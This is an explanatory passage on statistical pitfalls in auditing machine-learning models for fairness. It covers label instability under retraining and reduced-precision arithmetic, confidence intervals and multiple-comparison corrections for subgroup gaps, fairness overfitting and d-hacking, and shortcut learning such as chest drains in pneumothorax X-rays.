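The Catalan models were also much simpler, each adding up whole-number weights on 43 facts about a person, such as past violence or lack of a job. The Broward County data had 404 columns, which random forests can combine in far more ways. Cooper and colleagues' results support this explanation, since logistic regression was much steadier than random forests on the same defendants. Black and Fredrikson found the same pattern when they compared linear models with neural networks.

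The 78 models mostly assign the same labels, even though their weights differ a great deal. This makes sense if several risk factors tend to occur together, since models can then put weight on different factors and still give the same people high scores. Most of the people whose labels differed between models had scores close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo kept only models whose error was within one percentage point of the lowest they had found, while Cooper and colleagues kept every model their training process produced, however high its error.

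The Catalan models could all agree on a label and still be wrong. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score from any model, so that a person counts as high risk only if all 78 models label them high risk. This rule cut the false positive rate only from 43% to 28%, so all the models probably agreed on nearly two-thirds of a single model's wrong flags. That is about the same as the proportion of logistic regression's errors that were stable in Broward County.

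Some of these shared mistakes may come from a gap in the records. Officials need five years to establish that someone has not reoffended, so for people released from 2015 to 2018, the training data include only those who reoffended. About 55% of people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. Singh and Castillo trained their models to count errors on people who reoffended and people who did not equally, which offsets some of the imbalance. But they say the missing people are one reason why choosing the lowest score improved the results. All 78 models learned from the same incomplete records, so a vote among them could not have corrected the problem.

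### The same model on a different machine

A label can also change by accident without retraining. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, the records and the threshold fixed and changed only how computers did the arithmetic. Chips can multiply numbers with more or fewer digits, and using fewer is faster. They tested classifiers on public data about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions, including a small language model that read each person's record as text and answered a question about it.

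With standard 32-bit arithmetic, three graphics chips each reproduced all 204,204 of the model's decisions from a more precise reference run. With a faster setting that rounds numbers to about three significant digits before multiplying them, 41 decisions changed on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both chips. The same model could therefore give a person opposite labels on the two chips.

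This setting changed about one decision in 5,000. Rounding error can change a decision only if the person's score is closer to the threshold than the size of the error, so almost everyone's decision stays the same. None of the group comparisons that Zhang and Chu had planned in advance gave a different result.

Cheaper ways of running a model can have larger effects. Zhang and Chu ran a second language model in an 8-bit format that companies use to save money, and it predicted that 54% of 20,000 Californians were employed, compared with 45% in the reference run. The 8-bit run also passed a test for differences between men and women that the reference run had failed, though Zhang and Chu don't conclude that the cheaper version is fairer. The format can also round the model's stored weights, so it arguably produces a slightly different model.

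An agency that reruns a case on appeal should use the original software and settings, or it may wrongly conclude that the first result was a mistake. The agency should also record how far the score was from the threshold. If the distance is tiny, the label was an accident, even if every rerun on the same machine repeats it.

### Labels that are wrong every time

A self-consistency of 1 means only that the label doesn't depend on which of the recorded cases went into the training set. Cooper and colleagues point out that models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Noise, model bias and shortcuts can all produce the same wrong label every time, because resampling can't add a variable that the lender never recorded, let a linear model fit a curve, or remove the snow from the wolf photos.

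Fixing one of these causes can also make other labels less stable. For example, switching to a more flexible type of model may correct the labels of people whom a linear model always mislabelled but destabilise other people's labels, as results from decision trees on the Broward County data suggest.

Faulty outcome records can also produce stable wrong labels, which are harder to detect because the mistake is in the data that the models learn to predict. Singh and Castillo object to tools that use arrests to measure reoffending, because an arrest is not a conviction and police arrest some groups more often than others. If police wrongly arrested many people from one neighbourhood, a model trained on the arrests could consistently rate people who live there as dangerous. Those labels would look accurate when checked against the arrest records. Neither the resampling test nor a comparison of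 error rates based on the same records can detect this problem.

Cooper and colleagues suggest examining cases where the models agree with each other but not with the recorded outcome and, if these cases are concentrated in one group, checking whether that group's records are wrong. They leave this for future work, but it may be the most useful part of the test for an agency because it produces a short list of files for a person to read.

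### An accident that resampling repeats

The test can also err in the opposite direction and classify an accidental error as stable, as with the Williams graduate. Resampling draws only from the lender's records, so any Williams graduate in a resample is one of the three who defaulted.

About 5% of resamples will include none of the three defaults. If one default is enough for the program to learn a rule that refuses Williams, about 95% of the retrained models will refuse her. Her self-consistency will then be about 0.9, and the ensemble would label her with confidence. If the program needs three defaults, counting repeated copies, to learn the rule, about 58% of the models will refuse her, and her self-consistency will be 0.51.

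But nearly every model trained on new borrowers would approve her. So low self-consistency is good evidence that a label is an accident, but high self-consistency is weaker evidence that it isn't, especially for people who resemble only a few past cases.

George and colleagues tried to simulate chance in people's outcomes rather than in who ends up in the dataset. Their procedure trains a model, uses its estimated probabilities to generate a new outcome for each person, trains another model on the same people with their new outcomes, and repeats. If the model estimates a borrower's risk of default at 30%, she defaults in about 30% of the generated datasets, whatever she did in reality.

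Retraining on redrawn outcomes could remove the coincidence about Williams, but only if the first model hasn't already learned it. If that model gives Williams graduates a 95% risk of default, nearly all of them will default in the redrawn data, and the next model will learn the same rule. George and colleagues admit that their estimate is biased in general. In their extreme case, the first model outputs only probabilities of 0 or 1, so the redrawn outcomes never change and the estimated instability is zero for everyone.

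They also explain why no calculation can fully replace new data. A lender can't give its past borrowers the same loans again to see whether they would repay this time. It has to lend to more Williams graduates to find out whether they are a bad risk.

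## Is the gap between groups real?

An auditor can misjudge a group's error rate when the test data includes few of its members. Suppose a benefits agency tests its fraud model on claimants it knows to be innocent. The model flags 6 of the 20 from one group and 200 of the 1,000 from another, so the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. That looks like a serious disparity, but if the model had flagged two fewer people in the first group, the rates would have been equal.

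The question here is whether the gap would still appear if we tested the same model on other people from the same two groups. This differs from self-consistency, which concerns whether a person's label would stay the same if we retrained the model.

### How far chance can move a gap

The standard error of a gap is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. For rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people:

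standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the agency, the standard error of the gap is √(0.3 × 0.7/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 0.10, which is as large as the gap. Nearly all of this error comes from the group of 20, so testing another 100,000 people from the larger group would hardly reduce it.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. If auditors repeated the test on many samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap.

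| Innocent claimants flagged | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 (30%) and 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 10 points | −10 to 30 points |
| 600 of 2,000 (30%) and 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 10 points | 7 to 13 points |
| 4,400 of 20,000 (22%) and 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) | 2 points | 1 to 3 points |

The first interval includes zero, so the two groups may have the same false positive rate. The small group's rate may also be far higher, and 20 people are too few to tell which is true.

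Many audits skip this step and compare the gap with a fixed threshold. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. With a threshold of 5 points, an auditor would report the first gap in the table, which may be chance, and ignore the third, which almost certainly isn't. Some well-known gaps are too large to come from sampling chance. For example, the difference in false positive rates that ProPublica found between Black and white defendants is about 13 standard errors.

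The formula is unreliable for very small groups, so an auditor can use a permutation test instead. The auditor keeps the labels of all 1,020 innocent claimants and shuffles their group memberships thousands of times. In about one shuffle in five, the group of 20 gets six or more flags by chance, since shuffling removes any connection between group and label. This share is the p-value. By convention, auditors call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

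### Fifty groups, two or three false alarms

Auditors have good reason to test many groups. Imagine a lender that approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, the lender approves half of the applicants of each sex and each race, yet it refuses every Black woman. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this pattern and argued that auditors must look at combinations of characteristics.

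The number of subgroups grows quickly as an audit includes more attributes. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, even without age.

If a model treats everyone alike, an auditor who tests 50 subgroups at the 5% level will get 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Testing all 2,592 subgroups would produce about 130 false alarms on average.

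The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 subgroups a gap counts only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the gaps an auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on up to 0.05, then reports every gap up to the last one that passes.

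Suppose the five lowest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.012, and the other 45 are above 0.05. Without a correction the auditor would report five gaps. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four and Bonferroni leaves one.

Subgroups also overlap, since a Black woman of 60 belongs to several at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, handle this by resampling the test data to bound the gaps for all the groups together. An auditor can then flag groups that a model serves badly and certify those it serves well enough, even when there are infinitely many possible groups.

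### Groups too small to test

Correcting for many comparisons makes small groups harder to protect. If the normal flag rate is 20%, a single test on the agency's group of 20 needs at least 8 flags (40%) to show a significant excess. If the group's true rate is 30%, the model will flag 8 or more people only 23% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 50 subgroups raises the threshold to 11 flags, and the chance of detecting the gap falls below 2%.

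A test's power is the probability that it detects a real gap. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to calculate power before they collect data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 30% and 20%, the agency needs about 140 innocent people from the smaller group, or about 400 if it is testing 50 subgroups.

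Only some members of a group count towards an error rate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides Taiwanese credit card customers into about 285 subgroups by sex, education, marital status and age. The average subgroup has 53 people in the training data, but only 12 of them defaulted, so a comparison of how often the model catches defaulters uses an average of 12 people per subgroup.

Ferrara and colleagues compare how often a model makes a favourable decision inside and outside a group, using a test that depends on the group's size. If the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions, they use an ordinary confidence interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and updates on the observed decisions. It then draws many pairs of rates from the result and reports a disparity if the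 middle 95% of the differences within pairs excludes zero.

Ferrara and colleagues also work out how many refusals a group of a given size needs before the test reports that the model disadvantages it. If the model refuses 30% of the population, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals. If it refuses half, the group needs 9. If it refuses 90%, the test can never report a disadvantage for a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses every member. At a 90% refusal rate, all 35 members of a group would be refused by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is the threshold for one side of a 5% test. Ferrara and colleagues call sizes too small for the test to detect a disadvantage the "no-power" zone.

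They then split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, training and auditing a model each time. For one small group, the gap was above 10 points in roughly half of the splits, so an auditor with a 10-point threshold would have called the model fair or unfair depending on the split. The size-adaptive test found no significant gap in any split. But for one group in the census income data, its result also changed with the split.

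### Comparing six groups with two

A different mistake can produce a disparity even when the sample is large. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models treat people differently in decisions about job applicants, loans and patients. They gave each invented profile six names, suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Because the models can give different answers to the same input, the team also ran identical profiles repeatedly to measure this noise.

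An earlier draft divided the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the six versions of a profile by the typical difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which the draft described as a substantial disparity. But six scores spread more widely than two even if names make no difference. Two dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by about 4.1. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected ratio is 2.53/1.13 = 2.25, so nearly all of the 2.4 came from comparing six scores with two.

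The corrected method compares the spread of six scores with the spread that noise alone would give six scores. With this method, 10 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt exceeded the noise level, down from 32 with the old one. Most of those ten came from a model that gave almost identical answers every time, so there was hardly any noise to compare with.

Morla and colleagues also ran a permutation test, shuffling the six group labels within each profile to see whether some groups scored consistently higher than others. Four of the 34 combinations remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, all in hiring. In each, names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is much smaller than in the earlier draft but better supported. But each group had only five names, so the cause could be something about those names other than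 the group they suggest.

The same problem affects any audit that reports the largest gap among several groups, as Narla's did. Suppose a model flags 20% of people in each of six groups, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. The largest gap in the auditor's sample will average about 10 points, even though the true gaps are all zero.

### When fairness itself overfits

Developers who try to remove a chance gap can create a real one. Suppose the agency's model truly flags 20% of innocent people in both groups, but by bad luck it flags 6 of 20 in the small group. The developers raise that group's threshold until the model flags 4, a cut of one third. The model will then flag about 13% of new innocent people in that group and still flag 20% in the other, a gap of about 7 points.

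Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, using an ordinary method and three that penalise gaps between men and women. With every method, the gap was larger on new cases than on the training data, especially when there was little training data. Some of the fairness methods reduced this increase, but others made it up to twice as large as it was with ordinary training.

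Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the difference. The limit rises with how much the model depends on its particular training cases and with how unequal the groups are. It is roughly proportional to 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For 1,000 people, this is 0.0040 if the split is 500 to 500 and 0.0109 if it is 900 to 100, which is nearly three times as high. A guarantee of fairness based on training data is therefore weakest when one group is small, although the higher limit doesn't prove that overfitting will be three times worse.

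One remedy is to penalise only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested this during training on German credit records, with 500 training cases and about 32 subgroups. Almost none of the gaps there were significant. The method left the model's predictions about as good as before, whereas a strong penalty on every gap, with no allowance for chance, made them worse than giving every applicant the average risk. The method's advantage is smaller where more of the gaps are real. On the COMPAS data, it and a plain penalty both halved the significant part of the gaps, with nearly the same loss in prediction quality.

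Developers can also overfit by choosing among models. Suppose a lender trains 20 models that each have a true gap of 8 points and tests each on a different sample, where chance typically moves the measured gap by 3 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 2.4 points. If the lender reports only that model, it will appear to have nearly closed the gap, even though the model's true gap is still 8 points.

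If a lender tries models until one shows a small gap between groups, that gap may be small only by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a significant result. They trained four types of model on mortgage applications from Boston, using a method that reduces the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and repeated this on ten random splits of the data. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20%, while the other three averaged 9% to 11%. On its best split, however, its gap was 6.7%, the lowest of the four. A lender with only that split would have picked the type of model with the largest average gap as the fairest.

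This can happen by accident, but a company could also do it deliberately, to avoid the expense of looking for a model that is fair in general. Testing on another population can expose some cases. When Black and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from one area of Boston, its gap between groups was 8.7% there and 30.6% in another area.

The paper "D-hacking" recommends that developers test fairness on several splits of the data, commit to their tests in advance, record every analysis they run and give users a simple way to check the model on their own data. Cooper and colleagues showed that researchers who train only a few models can mistake chance for unfairness. D-hacking is the opposite error, mistaking chance for fairness. Reporting results for all the models would help to prevent both.

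### Who has to prove what

In American discrimination law, people who complain of a disparity generally have to show that it isn't due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that companies that call their models fair should face similar scrutiny. Without it, the smallest groups are at a disadvantage because they can rarely prove that a disparity is real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulates data with a 15-point gap between groups. Its test detected the gap in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 relevant members, but in only about 9% when it had 5. If an agency acts only on statistically significant gaps, it will go on treating the group of 5 badly, however much it harms each of them.

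Himmelreich and colleagues propose a condition they call minimal justice, which requires that the standard of fairness not be lower for some groups than for others. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proposed a measure that can fail this condition, because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population to allow for the uncertainty of small samples. Suppose the product must not exceed 0.01. A group that makes up 1% of the data can have a gap of 70 percentage points and still pass, since 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If an agency collects more records and raises the group's share to 2%, the result is 0.014 and the same model fails, so the agency has an incentive to collect less data about people the model may be harming.

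Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a model works well enough for every group, rather than equally well for all. An auditor they call the optimist presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, and one they call the pessimist presumes that it doesn't. Both use the range within 1.64 standard errors of a group's measured accuracy. The optimist passes the model if the top of the range reaches the required accuracy, and the pessimist passes it only if the bottom does. The table shows the results for a required accuracy of 80%.

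| Measured accuracy | People tested | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 53% to 87% | Pass | Fail |
| 70% | 2,000 | 68% to 72% | Fail | Fail |
| 90% | 20 | 79% to 100% | Pass | Fail |
| 90% | 2,000 | 89% to 91% | Pass | Pass |

Under the optimist's approach, a model that serves the group of 20 badly passes, and its owner has a reason not to test more people. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on 18 datasets by adding more people from the worst-placed group. The optimist's score tended to rise, which suggests that collecting more data helps in practice. But they measured accuracy partly on people the models had trained on, and accuracy measured that way tends to rise as more of the group is added to the training data.

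The pessimist's approach has the opposite problem with small groups. If a model labels every member of a group correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, so it would certify the model even for a group of one. An exact test avoids that error, but it can't certify a model at the 80% level for a group of fewer than 14, since a model with 80% accuracy would label 13 out of 13 people correctly by luck more than 5% of the time. An agency with 2,592 subgroups, some of them smaller than 14, could then never use any model, however good.

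Whichever presumption an agency adopts, some groups will be too small for their data to overturn it. Statistics can't determine which one to adopt, because that depends on which mistake is worse. Giving a film recommender the benefit of the doubt is reasonable, but the case is much weaker for a model used to accuse people of fraud, because people wrongly accused may be unable to pay their rent while they appeal.

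### Deciding what to do about a gap

A large enough sample will make almost any gap statistically significant, including the 2-point gap among 20,000 people, so an agency can't use significance to judge whether a gap matters. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets beforehand.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points. For the agency with 600 of 2,000 innocent people flagged in one group and 200 of 1,000 in the other, the lower limit of the gap is about 0.10 − 1.64 × 0.016, or 7 points. That is above the tolerance, so the auditor can certify a violation. If the tolerance were 8 points, the auditor could say that a gap exists but not that it is too large. The 2-point gap is real but acceptable under either tolerance. (Tang and colleagues calculate the limit with a different method, which avoids estimating the standard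 error separately.)

They offer separate tests for two purposes. Certifying a violation may lead to penalties, so that test limits false accusations against the model's owner. The screening test is meant to give early warnings, so it accepts more false alarms near the tolerance in order to miss fewer real problems. This answers the complaint about burdens of proof better than a single rule would, because a regulator can investigate on weaker evidence than it needs to impose a fine. But certifying a violation is harder under a tolerance than under a test for any gap at all, and the 6 flags among 20 people fail both.

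Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule that recommends one of four responses to a gap: mitigate it, collect more data, monitor it, or take no action. The rule considers the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval and the number of relevant people in the group. How strong the evidence must be depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting. The 600 flags among 2,000 people would be a candidate for mitigation and the 6 among 20 for more data, whereas a rule based on the gap alone would treat them the same.

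In Fan and Wang's simulations, the rule reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone, with fewer false alarms and missed problems. That figure depends on the loss they assigned to each kind of mistake. On real data nobody knows the right decision, so they checked whether the rule's recommendations stayed the same when they resampled the test cases. They acknowledge that a stable recommendation can still be morally or legally wrong.

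Waiting for more data can also become a way of doing nothing. As with the search for a cause, the agency doesn't have to keep acting on the model's flags while it waits. It could have officials check each flag in the small group until it has tested enough people. Learning curves can't replace this testing. They show whether more training data would narrow a gap, but the agency first needs more test data to find out whether there is one.

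When there are no more people in a group to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the result unresolved rather than concluding that the group is treated fairly. Auditors can combine the group with similar ones, although this may hide a problem that only one of them has. They can also look for other kinds of evidence, such as which variables the model uses, how those variables relate to group membership, and how officials have treated the group in the past.

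## When the bogus pattern follows group lines

A model can rely on a false clue that has nothing to do with sex or race, like the snow in the background of wolf photos, and still make more mistakes about one sex or race because the clue is more common in one group than in another. An auditor who compares error rates will find a real gap between the groups, caused by the same shortcut that a developer will find by inspecting the model. Researchers disagree about whether this makes spurious correlation and unfairness a single problem.

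### How a shortcut becomes a gap

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays, so many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in public collections show patients who have already been treated. In these collections, patients with drains are much more likely to have the label. Drains are also easier to detect than a collapsed lung, so a model can quickly reduce its training errors by relying on them. The model then tends to miss patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain, including those nobody has treated yet, who would benefit most from an automatic reading.

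Retraining on another sample from the same hospitals doesn't expose the problem, because that sample contains the same drains. An untreated patient gets the same wrong label nearly every time, so the resampling test would count the error as stable.

The shortcut produces a disparity if drains are more common in one group. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives the shares of men and of women with drains in two large chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and one from the NIH. From those shares we can work out the errors of an extreme model that bases its predictions only on drains.

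| Errors of a model that looks only for drains | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: patients without pneumothorax wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| CheXpert: patients with pneumothorax missed | 49.5% | 49.8% |
| NIH: patients with pneumothorax missed | 50.5% | 57.2% |

This model would wrongly flag more men in one collection and miss more women in the other, although its rule does not use sex. Real models also use the appearance of the lungs, so the effect should be smaller for them.

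### The gap between men and women in chest X-rays

Researchers already knew that networks trained to read chest X-rays worked better for one sex than the other, even when men and women each made up half of the training data. One suspected cause was breast tissue, which can obscure the lungs. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested this by cropping the bottom two-fifths off every X-ray to remove the breasts. The networks became slightly less accurate for both sexes, but the gap remained. On the NIH X-rays, networks detected pneumothorax better in men even after training only on women. On the CheXpert X-rays, they detected it better in women.

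Weng and colleagues then trained the networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH X-rays, whichever collection the network had trained on. Men's and women's bodies don't differ between collections in this way, so the cause had to be something about the X-rays or the patients in them, but the test couldn't show what. Testing on another source can also miss a shortcut that works in every source, such as the word PORTABLE.

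Olesen and colleagues looked for the cause by grouping X-rays that the network processed in similar ways and inspecting the groups where its predictions were best and worst. Drains stood out, as they had in earlier research. The network gave pneumothorax a higher probability when an X-ray showed a drain, in both collections, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had the condition.

They then balanced the test set for drains, the suspected feature. On CheXpert X-rays with the natural distribution of drains, the network's ability to rank patients differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When drains were equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

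This is good evidence, but it doesn't show that drains explain the whole gap. Only 972 CheXpert X-rays had drain labels, and a sample that small can hide a modest difference. The larger gaps were in the NIH collection, where nobody had labelled drains for patients without pneumothorax. The men and women in the groups that Olesen and colleagues inspected may also have differed in their other illnesses, which the team did not investigate. Still, the direction of the gap fits the drain explanation in both collections. More men than women had drains among NIH patients with pneumothorax, which made the condition easier to diagnose in men, and among CheXpert patients without it, which made it harder to rule out in men.

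In the original study, Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set only for drains, although *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes it as balanced for the wires of heart monitors too. Olesen and colleagues discussed the wires in their work on a different condition, atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the X-rays they checked from the network's worst group and 10% of those from its best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. So the network was probably treating wires as a sign of the disease. They suggested that wires might also explain the gap between the sexes for atelectasis, but they did not test this with a balanced test set.

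Balancing a test set does not change the model. A network that scores equally well for men and women on the balanced X-rays still misses untreated patients of both sexes, so an audit can find no gap even though the shortcut continues to cause harm.

### Correcting for the wrong groups

A hospital that finds a gap between men and women might rebalance its training data by sex. Alloula and colleagues tested this kind of response in experiments modelled on the X-ray case. In one, networks learned to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. In the training data, relying on the pacemaker gave the right answer for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other.

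Each sex already made up half of those data, so giving the sexes equal weight changes nothing, and the shortcut still works for 87.5% of patients. Developers can instead group patients by both pacemaker and diagnosis and give the four combinations equal weight. Each exception to the shortcut then counts seven times as much as each patient who fits it, and a pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis across the whole dataset.

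Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models on images and text, using four correction methods and many ways of dividing people into groups. Correcting with some divisions improved results a lot, but with others the results were worse than with no correction. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups in the correction, and that the best way to help one set of groups may be to correct for another.

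This favours looking for causes first, because a developer who knows only that the classifier does worse on women would rebalance the wrong thing. But nobody would have searched the X-rays for drains if researchers had not first compared the classifier's results for men and women.

### Exceptions that a model memorises

When a shortcut holds for almost all of the training data, overfitting can hide the harm the shortcut does. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. One task was to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images had different colour casts. In one version, 98% of the cancerous images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from the other.

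Colour alone gives the right answer for 784 of the 800 training images. The exceptions are eight cancerous and eight healthy images, few enough for the network to memorise from accidental details. Once it had memorised them, it made no mistakes in training, and nothing pushed it to learn what cancer looks like. The memorised details didn't help with new exceptions, so the network mostly went by colour and got them wrong.

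Average accuracy doesn't show this, so Delzer and Bender also reported worst-group accuracy. They sorted images into four groups by true label and by whether the suspected feature was present, then took the lowest group's accuracy. If the network used only colour, its average accuracy on data like the training set would be 98% and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

| Task | Misleading clue | Worst-group accuracy in training | Average accuracy on held-out data from the same source | Worst-group accuracy on test data |
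|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background | 100% | 97.5% | 1.8% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital | 100% | 99.0% | 9.2% |
| Is the person smiling? | Strength of a watermark | 100% | 77.5% | 1.0% |
| Is the person blond? | The person's sex | 100% | 92.0% | 38.2% |
| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Its size | 49.4% | 89.3% | 48.1% |

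The networks classified every group perfectly in training on seven of the nine datasets. On test data, worst-group accuracy was below 10% on four datasets, including three of those seven. The shortcut did less damage where it was harder to detect, as with a person's sex. In that task, the shortcut was a characteristic that fairness audits cover, so low worst-group accuracy was also a disparity between men and women.

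The two faults call for different remedies. If more images were added in the same proportions, colour would still be an excellent clue, but there would be more exceptions, which would make them harder to memorise. Delzer and Bender note that some standard correction methods had worked well in earlier studies with hundreds of exceptions. Those methods helped much less in their own tests with eight exceptions.

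Counterfactual knowledge distillation usually did best. It generates altered versions of the training images, asks an expert to label them and adds the ones that fooled the network to the training data. With this method, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.8% to 88.3% on the task with the squares but fell from 42.1% to 36.2% on one version of the cancer task. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because its "expert" was another network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped to develop the method.

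Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure when the smallest group has few examples. The held-out data in most of these tasks contained two exceptions of each kind, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models by worst-group accuracy was unreliable. A developer also has to suspect a feature and label it before defining the groups.

### A bookshelf in the background

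A tester can avoid many of these problems by changing only the suspected feature and running the model again. Journalists at Bavarian Public Broadcasting did this in 2021 with software from Retorio, a start-up that rates job applicants' personalities from video interviews. According to Narayanan, scores rose a lot when the journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind the applicant. Because nothing else in the video changed, the bookshelf must have caused the rise, unless the software scores identical videos differently, which a tester can check by submitting the same video twice.

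Accounts of the test differ on glasses. Narayanan reports that they also raised scores, while Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that they made an actress seem less conscientious. The software also rated her as much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Retorio replied that appearance counts in ordinary job interviews too. Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger said, according to downes.ca, that the software is meant to assist employers, not to decide whom they hire.

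Nobody outside the company knows how the software came to reward bookshelves. It may have overfitted to a few people in the training data or learned a shortcut. The test works in either case, and it doesn't require records of who did well in the job or information about groups.

Whether the bookshelf is also a fairness problem between groups depends on who has one. If its effect is the same for everyone, then:

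gap in average score = effect of the bookshelf × difference in the share of each group that has one

Suppose a bookshelf adds 10 points. If 60% of one group's applicants have one in view and 40% of another's do, the average gap is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. If the shares are equal, comparing group averages would show no gap, although applicants without a bookshelf would still score 10 points lower in every group. No published evidence links bookshelves to a protected group, but many Muslim women wear a headscarf for religious reasons, so a rule that responds to headscarves affects that group directly.

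Some clues are hard to alter in an image because they are spread across it or nobody has noticed them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) looks for such clues by comparing which regions of each image three networks rely on: the one under audit, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex, and a reference trained on data roughly balanced for that attribute. A region is suspect if the audited network and the sex-predicting network both emphasise it more than expected from the reference. Grouping images by these patterns helped to find sets with a large share of the errors. Weakening the signal from suspect regions inside the audited network, while strengthening the signal from relevant ones, generally narrowed the gaps between groups.

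### One formula for shortcuts and unfairness

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, argues that spurious correlation, imbalance in the data and unfairness can be equivalent in their effects on accuracy. Let A be any yes-or-no fact about a case, such as whether an X-ray shows a drain or whether the patient is a woman. Let Y be the true label and Ŷ the model's label. Mehta's measure is the conditional mutual information:

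I(Ŷ; A | Y)

This measures how much knowing A helps someone guess the model's label when they already know the true one. If A is the patient's sex, the measure is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds. If A is whether the patient has a drain, it is zero exactly when the model's labels for patients with the same diagnosis don't depend on drains. So it measures a shortcut or a disparity, depending on what A stands for.

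Mehta's theorem compares two problems with the same kinds of input and the same labels. If the measure differs between them by at most ε, worst-group accuracy should differ by at most a constant times √ε/η, where η is the overlap, roughly the share of cases with the same true label that look alike in both problems. The theorem requires enough overlap, typically at least 0.2, and a loss function that changes smoothly. Mehta adds that the equivalence fails if the supposedly spurious feature actually causes the outcome, or if the type of model matters more than the data.

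A second result converts the strength of a spurious correlation into an imbalance. The strength, α, is the share of positive cases with the feature minus the share of negative cases with it. The equivalent ratio of positives to negatives among cases with the feature is then:

r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α) × (share of positives)/(share of negatives)

Suppose 95% of cancerous images and 5% of healthy ones come from one hospital, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. Then α is 0.90 and r is 1.9/0.1 = 19, which means the hospital has 19 cancerous images for each healthy one.

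If the equivalence holds, developers can apply a method designed for shortcuts to a disparity. Mehta tested six pairs of problems, and the predicted differences in worst-group accuracy were within about half a point of the observed ones.

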